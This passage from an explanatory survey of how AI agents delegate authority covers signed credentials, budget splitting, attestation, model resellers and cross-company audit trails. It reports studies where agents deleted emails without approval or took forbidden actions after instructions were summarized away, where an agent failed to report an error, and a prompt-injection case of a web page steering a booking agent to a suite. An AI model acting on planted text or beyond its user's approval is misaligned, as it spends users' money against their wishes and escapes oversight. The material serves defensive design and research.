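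Asor's draft uses ordinary OAuth tokens instead. Each new token contains a hash of its parent, so nobody can attach it to a more generous one. It also restates the whole permission, which the hotel compares with the parent's. If the new token omits a limit, the hotel must reject the chain, because a missing limit would mean no limit. Each token works only with its holder's private key, which prevents the kind of theft that Biscuit permits.

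The draft's verification steps, though, specify which key must verify the first token but not which keys must verify the later ones. Unless the hotel requires each token to carry the previous holder's signature, anyone who has seen Ana's token could write a new one for themselves and attach it to hers.

None of these formats forces a company to reveal itself. An agent can pass on a Biscuit without adding a block. If a token works only with the agent's private key, the agent can sign requests on behalf of a hidden subcontractor. The ad companies that run "managed wrappers" stay out of the SupplyChain object in a similar way.

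### The Agent Identity Protocol

Biscuit is only a token format. It doesn't define how agents identify themselves or where the token goes in an MCP or A2A message. Prakash (2026), in *AIP*, adds these parts in the Agent Identity Protocol, published in March 2026. A single handoff uses a short signed token of 356 bytes. Longer chains use a Biscuit with three kinds of blocks:

- The authority block contains the identity of the person or system that starts the chain, the permitted tools, a budget, an expiry time and the maximum number of further handoffs, which is three by default.
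- Each delegation block names the agent that passes on the task and the one that receives it, narrows the limits and gives a reason for the handoff.
- The optional completion block records the result and the cost, as reported by the agent that did the work.

In an ordinary Biscuit, the signing key comes with the token and doesn't identify whoever added a block. Prakash's design has each agent sign with its own key, so the chain shows who agreed to what.

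Each delegation adds about 340 to 380 bytes. Ana's chain would have one authority block and two delegation blocks, totaling about 1.2 to 1.3 kilobytes. Even with five delegations, verification took less than a millisecond.

Prakash also timed a complete task in which one agent delegated to another and both used the model Gemini 2.5 Flash. The protocol added an average of 2.35 milliseconds to a task that took about 2.75 seconds, or 0.086%. These figures come from ten runs on one computer, with no real users and no network between companies. They show that the cryptography takes little time, but not how the protocol would perform between a travel company and a hotel.

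In the security test, the protocol rejected all 600 attack attempts. These consisted of six types of attack, each repeated 100 times:

| Attack | AIP | Ordinary signed token |
|---|---|---|
| Use a tool outside the permission | Rejected | Rejected |
| Delegate more often than allowed | Rejected | Accepted |
| Use an expired token | Rejected | Rejected |
| Sign with the wrong key | Rejected | Rejected |
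| Delegate without giving a reason | Rejected | Accepted |
| Change a character in the token | Rejected | Rejected |

Prakash designed the protocol and also chose the attacks. Repeating the same attack on software that follows fixed rules adds little information, so the result is closer to six successful tests than to 600. Both attacks that got past the ordinary token broke rules that AIP introduced and the ordinary token lacks. An agent that wants to hide its purpose can easily satisfy one of those rules by writing a false reason.

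The test is good evidence that the software enforces its own rules, but little evidence that it would withstand attackers who look for something the designer overlooked. The paper lists several attacks that the protocol doesn't prevent, including reuse of a stolen token before it expires and cooperation between dishonest agents, and the test included neither of these. An attempt by an independent team to break the protocol would provide much stronger evidence.

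Prakash also submitted the protocol to the IETF as an individual draft, *Agent Identity Protocol (AIP)* (2026), which was due to expire on September 28, 2026.

### The A2A delegation experiment

The experiment by Donno and colleagues is more useful for seeing which check stops which attack, because the researchers added the protections one at a time. The first version of their prototype, with agents for a client, a patient, a hospital and an insurer, had no protections beyond A2A itself. Each later version added another kind of evidence:

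| Evidence | What the insurer learns | Size added |
|---|---|---|
| Signed caller context | Which agent is calling, and about which claim | 483 bytes |
| Authorization evidence | What the patient's agent permitted, and through whom | 1,897 bytes |
| Signed request | Whether the caller wrote exactly this request | 977 bytes |

The 15 attacks included impersonating the sender, changing the text of the request, altering the amount or beneficiary, adding an unexpected agent, and reusing old messages. The researchers repeated five of them 100 times each. The software rejected all 500 attempts and accepted all 400 legitimate requests. Unlike Prakash, the researchers point out that repeating an attack doesn't measure the chance of catching other attacks.

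The hospital's signature proves that the hospital's agent sent the request, but not that the patient's agent permitted the amount. A genuine permission from the patient's agent doesn't show who is presenting it. The insurer therefore has to check the caller and the inherited authority separately, then confirm that this caller is entitled to use that authority.

Preventing reuse also takes two separate checks, one on the request's one-time number and one on the permission attached to it. Every handoff creates a new request with a new number, so the hospital's agent could sign a fresh request, attach a permission that the insurer had already accepted, and pass the first check. The insurer also has to record which permissions it has accepted. In the experiment, checking this record caught the attack.

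Attenuation would have prevented the one attack that succeeded, which added the right to approve reimbursements. The researchers tested the check on the delegation path in isolation. In the complete system, an outsider without the shared key couldn't have carried out the same attack.

The setup was simpler than Ana's booking, because all four agents had the path in advance. Each agent also kept its list of used numbers in its own memory, so a restart would erase it. The researchers didn't test what happens when two copies of a request arrive at the same moment or at different servers.

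### Two valid limits of 600 euros

Suppose the travel agent hires two booking agents to search in parallel and gives each a credential for up to 600 euros. Neither credential exceeds Ana's limit, so both are valid. If both agents book a room for 600 euros, Ana has two bookings and a bill for 1,200 euros. With *n* agents, the bill could reach *n* × 600 euros. A single agent could also run up a bill for 1,200 euros by showing one credential to two hotels.

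The rule can't prevent this because it compares each credential only with the one it came from. Asor notes that the draft's token format doesn't limit how many agents one party can delegate to. In Prakash's protocol, the budget is a ceiling for each token. The verifier checks that the budget isn't negative but doesn't add up what the agents have spent. Prakash leaves that tally to the software that runs the agents.

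One solution is to divide the money instead of copying the limit. In *Concordat* (2026), a system for running agents, a parent agent that hands over work must give the new agent part of its own allowance. If the parent starts with 600 euros and gives 250, it has 350 left. An early version accepted negative amounts, so a parent with 600 euros could "give" minus 300 and have 900. *L3M* (2026) treats the money as a loan, refuses loans larger than the parent's balance, and returns the loan to the parent when the child agent finishes.

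*Token Budgets* (2026) catalogs 63 incidents in which agents overran their budgets and uses the programming language Rust to prevent such mistakes. Splitting a budget uses up the original, and the compiler rejects any program that tries to spend the original afterwards. This works only inside one program, and any code there that can create budgets can still create a new one.

Failures make the accounting harder between companies. Suppose the travel agent lends 300 euros to a booking agent and gets no reply. It assumes the attempt failed, takes the money back and lends it to another agent, which books a room. Then the first booking also goes through, so the two agents have spent 600 euros from a loan of 300. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) addresses this by also counting payments whose outcome is uncertain. This is safer, but some of Ana's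 money could stay blocked while the travel agent finds out what happened.

Dividing the money also doesn't suit every task. If two agents are looking for a room at up to 600 euros, giving each 300 would make the search fail. Both need the full limit, but only one may use it. Publishers have the same problem when they offer one ad space through several routes and can sell it only once.

Someone therefore has to keep a shared count at the moment of payment. The hotels can't do it because neither knows about the other's booking. Ana's bank could, since both payments would reach it. The assistant could also add a macaroon condition that requires fresh approval from a budget service before each booking. The service would approve the first and refuse the second. But it would have to be online whenever an agent tried to book, and it would learn about every purchase.

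### The confused deputy

An agent with narrow permission from Ana may also have broad permissions of its own. Hardy, in *The Confused Deputy*, describes how this caused trouble long before AI agents, at a company called Tymshare that rented out computer time. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file for its debugging output. UT Austin's *The Confused Deputy* gives the steps:

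1. The compiler has permission to write to the system's billing file, so that it can record how much computer time each customer uses. Customers don't have this permission.
2. A customer names the billing file as the place for the debugging output.
3. The operating system checks whether the compiler may write to the billing file. It may, so the compiler overwrites the billing records.

The compiler was the "deputy". It had authority from the customer as well as its own, and the operating system had no way to distinguish which one the compiler was using.

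Ana's booking agent is in the same position, because it can also book under its own contract with the hotel. If planted text leads it to book a suite for 900 euros, the contract will cover the suite even though her credential doesn't.

The agent might also hold credentials from thousands of customers. Even if each is properly limited, the agent could still charge Ana's room to Bruno. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes designs that reduce this risk by keeping credentials away from the agent. In one, SUDP, the user approves a precise description of an operation. A separate program holds the credentials and carries out only that operation, so the agent's model can't choose the wrong credential.

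Asor argues that planted text can't lead an agent to use authority its parent lacked. This is true as long as the agent has no other source of authority, but the text can still lead it to misuse what it has. If a fraudster advertised a fake hotel in Lisbon for 550 euros, booking it would satisfy every limit in Ana's credential. The 404bot seller similarly sold fake ad space under a genuine permission.

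### Checking offline or asking a server

Biscuit and Asor's chains allow the kind of offline check Reece wanted for reliability and privacy. The hotel still needs a trustworthy copy of the first public key, so the problem of first contact remains.

The alternative is to consult a central system before every action. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) proposes one that keeps a live map of users, agents, delegations and resources. Suppose Bob may read a folder and delegates that permission to an agent for an hour. The agent can open the folder only while the delegation is valid and the agent has an active session in the right part of the organization. If an administrator ends the session, the next check fails. A credential checked offline would still work until it expired or the verifier downloaded a new list showing that it had been withdrawn.

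Narrowing a credential also leaves the original valid. After the travel agent creates the 560-euro version, it still holds the one for 600 euros. Asor recommends lifetimes of seconds to minutes for the credentials that agents use to act, but such a credential may expire while the agent waits for Ana's approval or for a room to become available.

Speed is a weaker argument for offline checking than reliability, privacy and the lack of a server that every company trusts. Prakash's agents spent more than 99.9% of their time waiting for language models. A central server that took 50 milliseconds to answer would add less than 2% to a task of 2.75 seconds. Prakash compared the protocol with unprotected agents and ordinary signed tokens but left a comparison with a real OAuth server for later. Ibrahim and Li assume that there is a server everyone trusts, which is reasonable inside one company but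 not for Ana and a hotel in Lisbon.

The hotel can check a booking's city, dates, price and time against Ana's limits offline, but it can't tell from the credential whether another hotel has already taken her money or whether she canceled the trip an hour ago. For a cheap booking with free cancellation, a short-lived offline credential is probably enough. For an expensive one, the hotel or the bank should also check with a service that keeps a current total of her spending.

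### "Only a quiet hotel"

All of these limits work because a computer can check them the same way every time. It can check that 560 is less than 600 and whether Lisbon is on the list. If Ana also asks for a quiet hotel, the assistant can add "quiet" to the credential, and no intermediary can remove it, but the hotel still has to decide whether a room counts as quiet.

Hassan's draft avoids questions of meaning by comparing permissions as exact strings of characters. In its car rental example, one agent holds the permissions `booking:read`, `booking:create` and `payment:authorize` and passes on only the first two. Any verifier can confirm that the shorter list is part of the longer one. But if Ana permits `hotel:book` and the assistant passes on `hotel:book:quiet`, the verifier must reject the chain because the strings differ, even though a person would read the second permission as narrower.

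Asor's draft is more flexible. It defines maximums, lists of allowed or forbidden values, prefixes and rankings, and lets others register new types of condition. A verifier that doesn't recognize a type must refuse the action. So if the hotel's software has no definition of "quiet", it will refuse Ana's booking rather than ignore one of her conditions.

A shared definition would help only partly. Ibrahim and Li point out that narrowing a permission requires a rule for deciding which permissions are narrower than others, and that this rule differs between fields. Whether "a small hotel with a courtyard" is narrower than "a quiet hotel" depends on the courtyard and on whether Ana minds church bells more than traffic. The hotel also has an interest in the answer, since it loses the booking if it admits that its rooms are noisy.

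The assistant could translate the wish into limits that a computer can check. It might read reviews, pick five hotels and permit only those, or require a room that doesn't face the street. Every later party would then have to respect those limits. However, a language model does the translating, and the cryptography protects the limits even if the model chose them badly. Zhou and Zhang similarly write that choosing the scope may depend on a model, while cryptography only prevents later agents from expanding it.

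Ana could check the list before the assistant passes it on, or a review service she trusts could confirm that a room is quiet. Either would give the hotel something definite to verify. But a person or company still has to make the judgment, and the credential only records the result.

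## Showing that an agent and its output are unaltered

Ana's credential tells the hotel what the booking agent may do, but not whether the agent is still the program its operator tested. "Unaltered" can refer to several parts of the system, and each needs its own evidence:

| What should be the same | Evidence | Whom the hotel has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) | A signed model file, plus proof that the server loaded it | The model's publisher and the chip maker |
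| The program around the model | Remote attestation | The chip maker and whoever supplies the expected value |
| The standing instructions | A hash of the text, covered by the attestation | The same parties, plus whoever approved the text |
| The task | Ana's signature on her request | Ana's phone |
| The output | The operator's signature on a hash of the output | The operator |

An operator can rewrite the standing instructions without touching the weights, so a hotel that checks only the model would miss the change.

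### Remote attestation

*Attestation* is signed evidence about which software or hardware is running. For the booking agent, it would work like this:

1. The booking company starts the agent in a *trusted execution environment*, a part of the machine's memory that the processor isolates from everything else, including the company's own administrators.
2. The hardware hashes the software it loads there. The resulting hash is the *measurement*.
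3. The hotel sends a random number. The processor puts the number and the measurement in a report and signs it with a private key that stays in the hardware. The random number shows that the report is new.
4. The hotel uses the chip maker's certificate to check the signature, then compares the measurement with the value it expects for the approved software.

Few hotels could judge such a report themselves. In the standard architecture, RFC Editor's *RFC 9334*, a separate party appraises the evidence and sends the hotel a result. That party needs expected values from a source it trusts, according to an abstract in IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts*. Cohere's *Remote Attestation* documents a service that runs AI models in protected memory. For that service, a Cohere program on the customer's side appraises evidence from AMD hardware, and an Intel service appraises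 evidence from Intel hardware.

The comparison is useful only if somebody knows what the expected software does. The booking company probably keeps its code secret, so the hotel would see a matching hash without knowing whether the program is any good. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a solution in which an auditor inspects the code and ties the audit to the code's hash. The hotel could then rely on the audit without seeing the code, but the company would need a new audit after every update.

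The measurement can also miss the agent's standing instructions. If the program reads them from a separate file after it starts, the operator can change the file without changing the measurement. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) therefore compares the model, the tools and a hash of the standing instructions with approved values just before the model runs, and stops if anything differs. In the prototype these are ordinary comparisons inside one program, without signed reports, so an outside hotel couldn't rely on the checks. The prototype also doesn't repeat them for agents that the request reaches later, such as the booking agent in Ana's case.

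Companies can use a simpler check internally. Otsuka and colleagues describe SPIRE, software that inspects a program before issuing it a credential, for example by checking the hash of the package it runs from. The hotel could accept such a credential, but it would have to trust the booking company to inspect its programs honestly.

### Signed model files

A publisher can sign a model much like any other download, by hashing each file, signing the list of hashes, and publishing the signature with the model. Otsuka and colleagues point to Sigstore, a system for signing software, and SLSA, a framework for recording how software was produced. Both can also help document how a company trained and fine-tuned a model. A model card, the usual public description of a model, does not provide such proof.

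A signature on a file doesn't show which model a server is running, because an operator can download the signed file and then run a cheaper model. Attestation can show this if the measured program checks the signature before it loads the weights. NVIDIA describes a related arrangement in which the server receives the key to decrypt a model only after its hardware passes attestation.

### Services that offer attestation

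Several large companies run or have designed AI services of this type. Apple announced in June 2026 that its Private Cloud Compute would expand to Google's data centers and NVIDIA's graphics processors, according to *Apple Just Made the Case for Confidential AI* (Shaik, 2026), a post from a company that sells similar technology. Google Cloud offers machines whose attestation covers both the main processor and the graphics processor, where large models mostly run. Sun and Guzzo (2026) presented a system at TikTok, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* describes a design for protecting both customers' data and the model.

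These systems mainly let customers check a server before they send it private data. The hotel instead needs to check a program that is contacting it. The same cryptography would work, but the booking company would have to produce the evidence for a hotel it doesn't know.

Outsiders also can't always check the existing services. *OpenPcc* (2026) finds the guarantees of Google's Private AI Compute hard to verify. *Is private inference real yet?*, a web page that regularly tests such services, lists models for which the provider returned no attestation or didn't answer in time. It also warns that a passing result doesn't cover the whole path between the customer and the model. Researchers have also found flaws in several generations of the hardware, and an attacker who extracts a chip's signing key can sign false measurements.

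### Models behind a company's interface

Many agents use a model hosted by a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic. If the booking agent does this, attestation of its server would cover the program that sends text to the model, but not the model that selects the room. To provide attestation for the model, the company would have to change its systems, which *VET Your Agent* (2025) describes as typically infeasible for large services.

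A model's answer usually includes the model's name, but whoever sends the answer can write any name there. This matters most when the agent reaches the model through a reseller. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 model connections from three unofficial resellers by comparing the style of their answers with that of known models, and 11 failed. On a set of medical questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 84% correctly through Google and about 37% through the resellers. A failed test suggests that a reseller swapped the model, but doesn't prove it.

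Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What the Middleman Delivers*, tested 20 resellers of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 in the same way, using factual questions that cheaper models tend to get wrong. Seven of the ten resellers that undercut the official price gave noticeably different answers for at least one model, compared with two of the other ten. The sample is too small to be sure that price explains the difference. When they repeated the test 11 to 18 days later, 7 of 35 reseller-model combinations had switched between passing and failing, so a single test soon goes out of date.

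Five resellers also reported 4,200 to 60,000 more units of input text than the official service did for the same requests. They may have added hidden instructions or counted differently, and a customer can't tell which. In the first round, four resellers returned requests to use tools even though the researchers had disabled tools.

A better statistical test, *API-TAIL* (2026), can detect a provider that answers only 10% of requests with a different model. It needs a few hundred requests, which cost cents in total. But the tester needs a copy of the genuine model to score the answers on its own machine. *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* (2026) also warns that a determined provider can train a weaker model to pass this kind of check. The hotel can't run any of these tests because it talks only to the booking agent.

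In *AEX*, Guan (2026) proposes that model companies sign a statement linking each request to its response, which they could do without opening their servers to inspection. Intermediaries with good reasons to change a message can add signed receipts for their changes, which the first version of ads.cert didn't allow. The company's signature shows that it gave this answer to this request, but not which weights it used or whether it added hidden instructions.

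Such signatures would also protect the path back to the agent. A reseller between the agent and the model has to decrypt every message to forward it, so it can change a command before the agent carries it out. *Rewriting the Response Path* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 428 such services, nine of which inserted code into responses. It proposes that model companies sign only the parts of a response that the agent will act on. In the paper's test, this caught every altered response, rejected no unaltered ones and added less than 0.02% to the response time.

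### Signing each output and each handoff

Suppose Ana finds a 900-euro suite on her bill. Someone has to establish which company sent the booking and whether the company before it in the chain had passed on the task. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Liu and Yu, 2026) proposes two kinds of records for establishing both facts.

The first is a signed hash of each output. When the booking agent produces a reservation message, the software that hosts the agent hashes the message and signs the hash together with the company's name, an expiry time and a one-time number. As with credentials under AIMS, the agent never has the signing key. The hotel can hash the message it received and compare the result with the signed hash.

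The second kind records each handoff. Liu and Yu compare three ways to build it. Below, A is the travel company, which passes on the task (the "parent"), and B is the booking company, which receives it (the "child"):

```
Signed list       h = hash(A's record)
                  Sign(skB, B's record + h)

Merkle chain      r = combined hash of all records so far
                  Sign(skB, B's record + r)

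Co-signed graph   t = label + hash(A's record) + B's record
                  Sign(skA, t)  and  Sign(skB, t)
```

In the signed list, each record contains the hash of the previous record. A Merkle chain combines the hashes of all the records into a single hash, which makes it possible to prove that a record belongs to the chain without showing the others. The co-signed graph requires both companies to sign when a task passes between them. It is a graph because tasks can branch.

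As long as every key stays secret, all three designs reveal whether someone has removed a record from the middle, inserted one from another chain or edited one later. Each record also includes its position in the chain, so nobody can cut off part of the chain unnoticed.

The designs differ when someone steals B's key. Suppose the thief wants to book with the hotel and make it look as though the travel company ordered the booking. With the signed list, the thief takes a genuine record from the travel company, puts its hash in a new record and signs the new record with the stolen key. Every check succeeds because the travel company did not have to sign this handoff. The Merkle chain fails in the same way, since the thief can also recompute the combined hash.

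With the co-signed graph, the thief also needs the travel company's signature on *t*. An old signature won't work because *t* contains everything in the new record, including its one-time number and the hash of its output. The thief would have to forge a signature or steal a second key.

| Stolen key | What the thief tries | Signed list or Merkle chain | Co-signed graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booking company's | Invent a task from the travel company | Accepted | Rejected |
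| Travel company's | Change its record after the booking company has referred to it | Rejected | Rejected |
| Either company's | Rewrite that company's own latest records | Accepted | Accepted |
| Both | Invent a handoff between the two | Accepted | Accepted |

The protection depends on the travel company signing only for tasks it handed out. If its server automatically signed whatever a partner sent, the thief could get a signature by asking for one. The server also has to be online, because the handoff fails without its signature. Since *t* includes the output's hash, the travel company signs after the booking agent has done its work. Its signature therefore confirms the handoff but doesn't replace a credential that limits the booking in advance.

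Liu and colleagues proposed a delegation chain for OAuth that has a place for the signature of the agent passing on a task, but they only recommend using it. Liu and Yu's result is a good reason to require that signature between companies.

Liu and Yu tested the software with 27,000 altered records, and it accepted none. They point out that this shows only that the software applies its rules correctly. Checking the handoff records in chains of depth five took an average of 24 microseconds for the signed list, 73 for the Merkle chain and 499 for the co-signed graph.

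They also ran a small task in which one agent found another through its A2A card, and the second agent called an MCP tool and wrote an answer with a language model:

| Records | Average time for the task | Size of the evidence | Claim made with only a stolen child key |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 770.8 ms | none | No way to check |
| Signed list | 826.2 ms | 1,868 bytes | Accepted |
| Co-signed graph | 813.1 ms | 2,096 bytes | Rejected |

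Each row covers 30 tasks. The co-signed graph was faster than the signed list even though it requires more work, so differences of this size are mostly due to chance. The model took about 680 milliseconds of each task, so the extra signature adds relatively little time.

In a larger test on three Amazon cloud servers, all 1,000 valid two-company chains passed. Creating the records took an average of 3.7 milliseconds and checking them took 5.0 milliseconds, without encrypted connections or a model. The researchers controlled all three servers, so the test doesn't show how long a real travel company would take to answer. The design also assumes a registry that admits only legitimate companies. If anyone could register, a fraudster could sign both sides of a handoff under two new names.

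### Instructions that change between hops

A signed output may still be based on an inaccurate version of Ana's request. Agents usually describe a task to the next agent in their own words, and a long-running agent also summarizes its own history when it runs out of space. Either can change the request without anyone tampering with the system.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, told an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to delete any until the user approved. In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before its history was summarized, but in 30 of them it deleted emails without approval afterwards. In 28 of those 30, the summary had left out the instruction to wait for approval. Repeating the instruction after the summary reduced the number of sessions with unapproved deletions to 13.

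Across a larger set of tests, summaries kept an average of only 17% of such conditions, but GPT-5.4-mini kept between 6.7% and 98%, depending on the setting. Some summarizers kept about 90% when the history was a tenth as long. The average is therefore a poor estimate for a short hotel request, but a condition that Ana mentions early in a long conversation could easily be lost.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, studied handoffs between agents. A first agent correctly found that a task needed an approval that was still missing. A second step rewrote this finding for another agent, which then chose what to do:

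| How the finding reached the next agent | Requirement weakened or lost | Next agent chose the forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
| Passed on directly | 0% | 0% |
| Shortened over several simulated hops | 97.2% | 31.9% |
| Shortened, but with fixed fields kept | 27.8% | 0% |
| Approval left for the next agent to sort out | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Repeatedly described as low risk | 76.4% | 33.3% |

The rewritten text often still mentioned the missing approval, but as a "formality" that shouldn't hold up the work. The researchers designed the rewriting steps to put pressure on the requirement and told the last agent to treat mere caveats as no obstacle, so the results don't estimate how often this happens in practice. Comparing the rows is still informative, because the task and the permissions were the same in each.

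*AppSci-Bench* (2026) measured a more ordinary kind of loss, in which one agent directed others to build software. The directing agent had a required field name but failed to pass it on in 29 of 292 cases (9.9%), all in tasks that involved attachments. Information can also be lost on the way back. *Lost in Delegation* (2026) describes an agent that couldn't open a website and didn't report this, so the agent above it kept sending the same request.

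Summaries can also add permissions or restrictions that nobody gave. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (Chu, 2026) examined summaries that two small open models wrote for themselves. Between 1.2% and 2.4% of the summaries contained an invented restriction, and between 0.1% and 1.3% contained a false permission. In one case, a summary listed a change as approved after a manager had withdrawn the approval. When Chu replaced the false permissions with neutral text, unauthorized actions fell from 24 to 7 in 120 runs, and from 17 to 11 in a later set of 48.

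Keeping the conditions separate from the summary works much better than relying on the summary to include them. Wang and colleagues extracted the conditions in a separate step and attached them afterwards, which preserved more than 90% of them. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, restoring the full description of the missing approval reduced forbidden actions from 85.2% to zero.

For Ana's booking, the assistant could attach her original words, signed by her phone, to the task, and every later agent could compare its instructions with them. If she had written that she uses a wheelchair, the booking agent would see it even if the travel agent's summary left it out. But every company in the chain would see it too.

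### Text the agent reads after the check

An agent that receives Ana's exact words may still follow someone else's instructions. Suppose the booking agent passes attestation and then opens a hotel's web page, where someone has planted a sentence telling AI agents that all guests must book the suite. If the agent obeys, its weights, program and standing instructions are unchanged, Ana's signed request is intact, and the operator's signature on the booking is valid. The hotel could check every row of the table at the start of this section and find nothing wrong.

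Attesting more often wouldn't detect the planted sentence. The sentence is in the agent's working text, and nobody can publish an expected hash for text that changes with every message.

Surapani and colleagues treat this as a way around authorization, because the agent acts on a stranger's text with the user's authority. They distinguish between a record of who gave authority to whom and a record of where each piece of text came from. Credentials and co-signed handoffs provide only the first. To catch the planted sentence, the software that approves the agent's actions would also need a record showing that the idea of booking a suite came from a web page and not from Ana. The booking company could keep this record in its own system, but the hotel would have to trust that it was accurate.

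Another approach is to check what the agent does. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) proposes a system for supercomputers that attests whether an agent's actions stay within limits derived from its assigned job. Like a credential containing Ana's limit, this could stop the agent from booking a suite for 900 euros, but not from choosing a worse room at 590 because of instructions on a web page. In that case, Liu and Yu's records would contain a valid signature on the choice, and Ana could at least prove which company had sent it.

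## Audit records and withdrawal of authority

Ana can prove which company booked the wrong room only if she can get the records. Each company in the chain keeps its own, so someone has to match the travel company's entries to the hotel's. This requires an identifier that every company copied into its records, clocks and formats that agree, records that still exist, and a right to see them. Advertisers had difficulty doing this when they tried to trace their own spending.

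### The first ISBA audit

In 2018 the British advertisers' association ISBA hired the accounting firm PwC to find out how much of its members' money reached publishers. The study (ISBA, 2020) covered 15 advertisers, including Unilever and Tesco, and 12 publishers, including The Guardian and The Telegraph. PwC also collected data from five buying platforms and six selling platforms.

The advertisers' campaigns had placed 267 million ads on those publishers' sites. PwC could match only 31 million of them (12%) between the buying and selling platforms. Companies had recorded the same kinds of events in different ways, as these examples of dates from the study show:

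```
1581900137000
2020-01-14-20:44:29
2019-11-11
11.01.20
```

The first counts the milliseconds since the start of 1970 and means 00:42 UTC on February 17, 2020. The third has no time of day, so it can't distinguish one ad from thousands of others that day. The last could mean January 11 or November 1. Amounts were just as inconsistent. One example was in whole pennies, although a single ad often costs less than a penny, and another was in dollars to 19 decimal places.

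Getting the data was also difficult. Up to four parties had to approve the release of one data set for one part of one chain. Contracts and data retention periods differed between companies. These problems added nine months to the study. According to VideoWeek (2023), many companies supplied only totals instead of a record for each ad, or supplied nothing because they weren't sure what they could legally share.

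Even for the matched ads, the winning bid in the buying platform's records often differed from the revenue in the selling platform's. Publishers received 51% of the money on average, and PwC could assign another 34% to known fees. It couldn't explain the remaining 15%. In individual chains the unexplained share ranged from 0% to 86%.

Some people concluded that intermediaries had taken the money, but ISBA listed more ordinary possibilities, including fees missing from the data, currency conversion and resale between platforms. Sam Tomlinson, who led the study, argues in PwC's *Where does your online advertising spend really go?* that the "real story" was data access and quality. The study can't rule out theft, because incompatible records and a dishonest intermediary can leave the same gap.

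### What improved by 2023

ISBA's *Second Programmatic Supply Chain Transparency Study* compares the results of the two audits:

| | 2020 study | 2023 study |
|---|---|---|
| Ads matched | 12% | 58% |
| Spending that PwC couldn't explain | 15% | 3% |
| Time needed | 18 months | 9 months |

Mi3, an Australian trade publication, attributes the better matching to standardized data, better access to detailed logs and clearer contracts. ISBA also credits a toolkit for financial audits released in February 2022. Experience may have helped too, since PepsiCo and Vodafone took part in both studies. None of these explanations involves signatures or other new cryptography.

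Critics told Mi3 that companies still couldn't match 96% of ads from end to end. That figure and the 58% probably measure different things, which would explain why they seem to conflict. ISBA's 2020 match rate covered only ads on the participating publishers' sites, which were 19% of the ads the advertisers bought. The 31 million matched ads were therefore about 2% of the total. If the critics counted every ad in 2023, their figure would mean the matched share had risen to 4%.

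The Association of National Advertisers (ANA), ISBA's American counterpart, also examined what the money had bought. Its original transparency study covered 21 marketers, $123 million and 35.5 billion ads. According to ANA, only 36 cents of each dollar entering a buying platform effectively reached consumers. Transaction costs took 29 cents. The other 35 cents went to ads that people couldn't see, ads shown to bots, ads whose visibility nobody could measure, and websites that exist mainly to carry advertising.

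The 36 cents can't be compared directly with ISBA's 51%, because ISBA counted what publishers received whether or not anyone saw the ad. The difference matters for Ana because a complete payment record could show that her money reached the hotel, but not that the room was quiet.

The average campaign in the American study ran on 44,000 websites and apps, according to the law firm Reed Smith, which contributed to the report. No advertiser can negotiate access to records with that many companies after a problem arises. Agents could also use far more services than their users know about, so the companies that run those services need to agree on access to their records before they accept a task.

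### A shared trail for agents

Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, propose audit records for agents. In their example, a traveler asks for a cheap flight and gets a business-class ticket that can't be canceled. Three agents handled the request, one each for the traveler, a booking agency and the airline, and the traveler can't tell which was at fault.

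Under their proposal, each party records its own part and copies a shared trace ID from the request it received. Each record also names the one before it. If Ana ended up with a 900-euro suite, the records might look like this in simplified form:

```
trace  record  parent  written for    content
t-81   int-1   -       Ana            Lisbon, 3 nights, max 600 EUR
t-81   del-1   int-1   assistant      to travel agent, max 600 EUR
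t-81   del-2   del-1   travel agent   to booking agent, max 900 EUR
t-81   act-1   del-2   hotel          suite booked, 900 EUR
```

An auditor starts with the booking and follows the parent column back to Ana. The limit changed at `del-2`, when the travel agent hired the booking agent. The parent column also gives the order of events when the companies' clocks disagree.

The example uses records of interactions with the user, delegations and actions. The proposal's fourth type records changes in permission. If Ana approved the higher price, the trail should include a record of the old limit, the new limit and her approval. Without one, either the travel agent raised the limit by itself or somebody failed to record her approval.

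A company can change the records it keeps about itself. Kühlewind and Birkholz therefore want an independent service to sign and store the records, and to register important ones in a *transparency log*. Companies can add entries to such a log but can't alter or delete them. The log issues a receipt proving that a record existed in that form when it was registered.

The receipt doesn't prove that the record was true. The travel company could register a limit of 600 euros and send the booking agent a limit of 900. If the booking company then recorded 900, the auditor would have two valid receipts for contradictory records. Requiring both companies to sign a single handoff record would prevent this, because they would have to agree on its text.

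Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that their design doesn't help if a service refuses to record what happened, or if all the operators collude to deceive the auditor. They also leave several practical matters to later documents, including how long companies should keep records. If the booking company deletes its logs after 30 days and Ana disputes the charge after 60, the shared trace ID is no use.

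Sweeney's draft *Credential Delegation Protocol for AI Agents in Multi-System Environments* (2026) finds that no standard provides a portable record of which agent used whose credential, for what, when and through which chain. In Sweeney's design, a central server holds the user's real credentials and makes each call for the agent. The server can therefore log every use in one place, but it has the usual privacy and reliability drawbacks of centralization.

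*Identity Propagation Context for Multi-Hop Delegation in OAuth 2.0 Environments* (Sharma, 2026) instead proposes sending a signed list of the user and agents with the request. Each service that forwards the list across a trust boundary checks the previous service's signature and signs the list again with its own key. As with ads.cert 2.0, the last service can verify only the signature of the service directly before it and must rely on that service for the rest. Sharma limits the design to a single trust domain, so it could work inside the travel company but not between Ana's assistant and the hotel.

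### The AUDIT session

In May 2026, supporters of the audit architecture asked the IETF to consider forming a working group. Kühlewind (2026) proposed in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* that the group define common audit records and a way to pass the shared identifiers between companies. The group would combine these with existing standards for OAuth, attestation and transparency logs.

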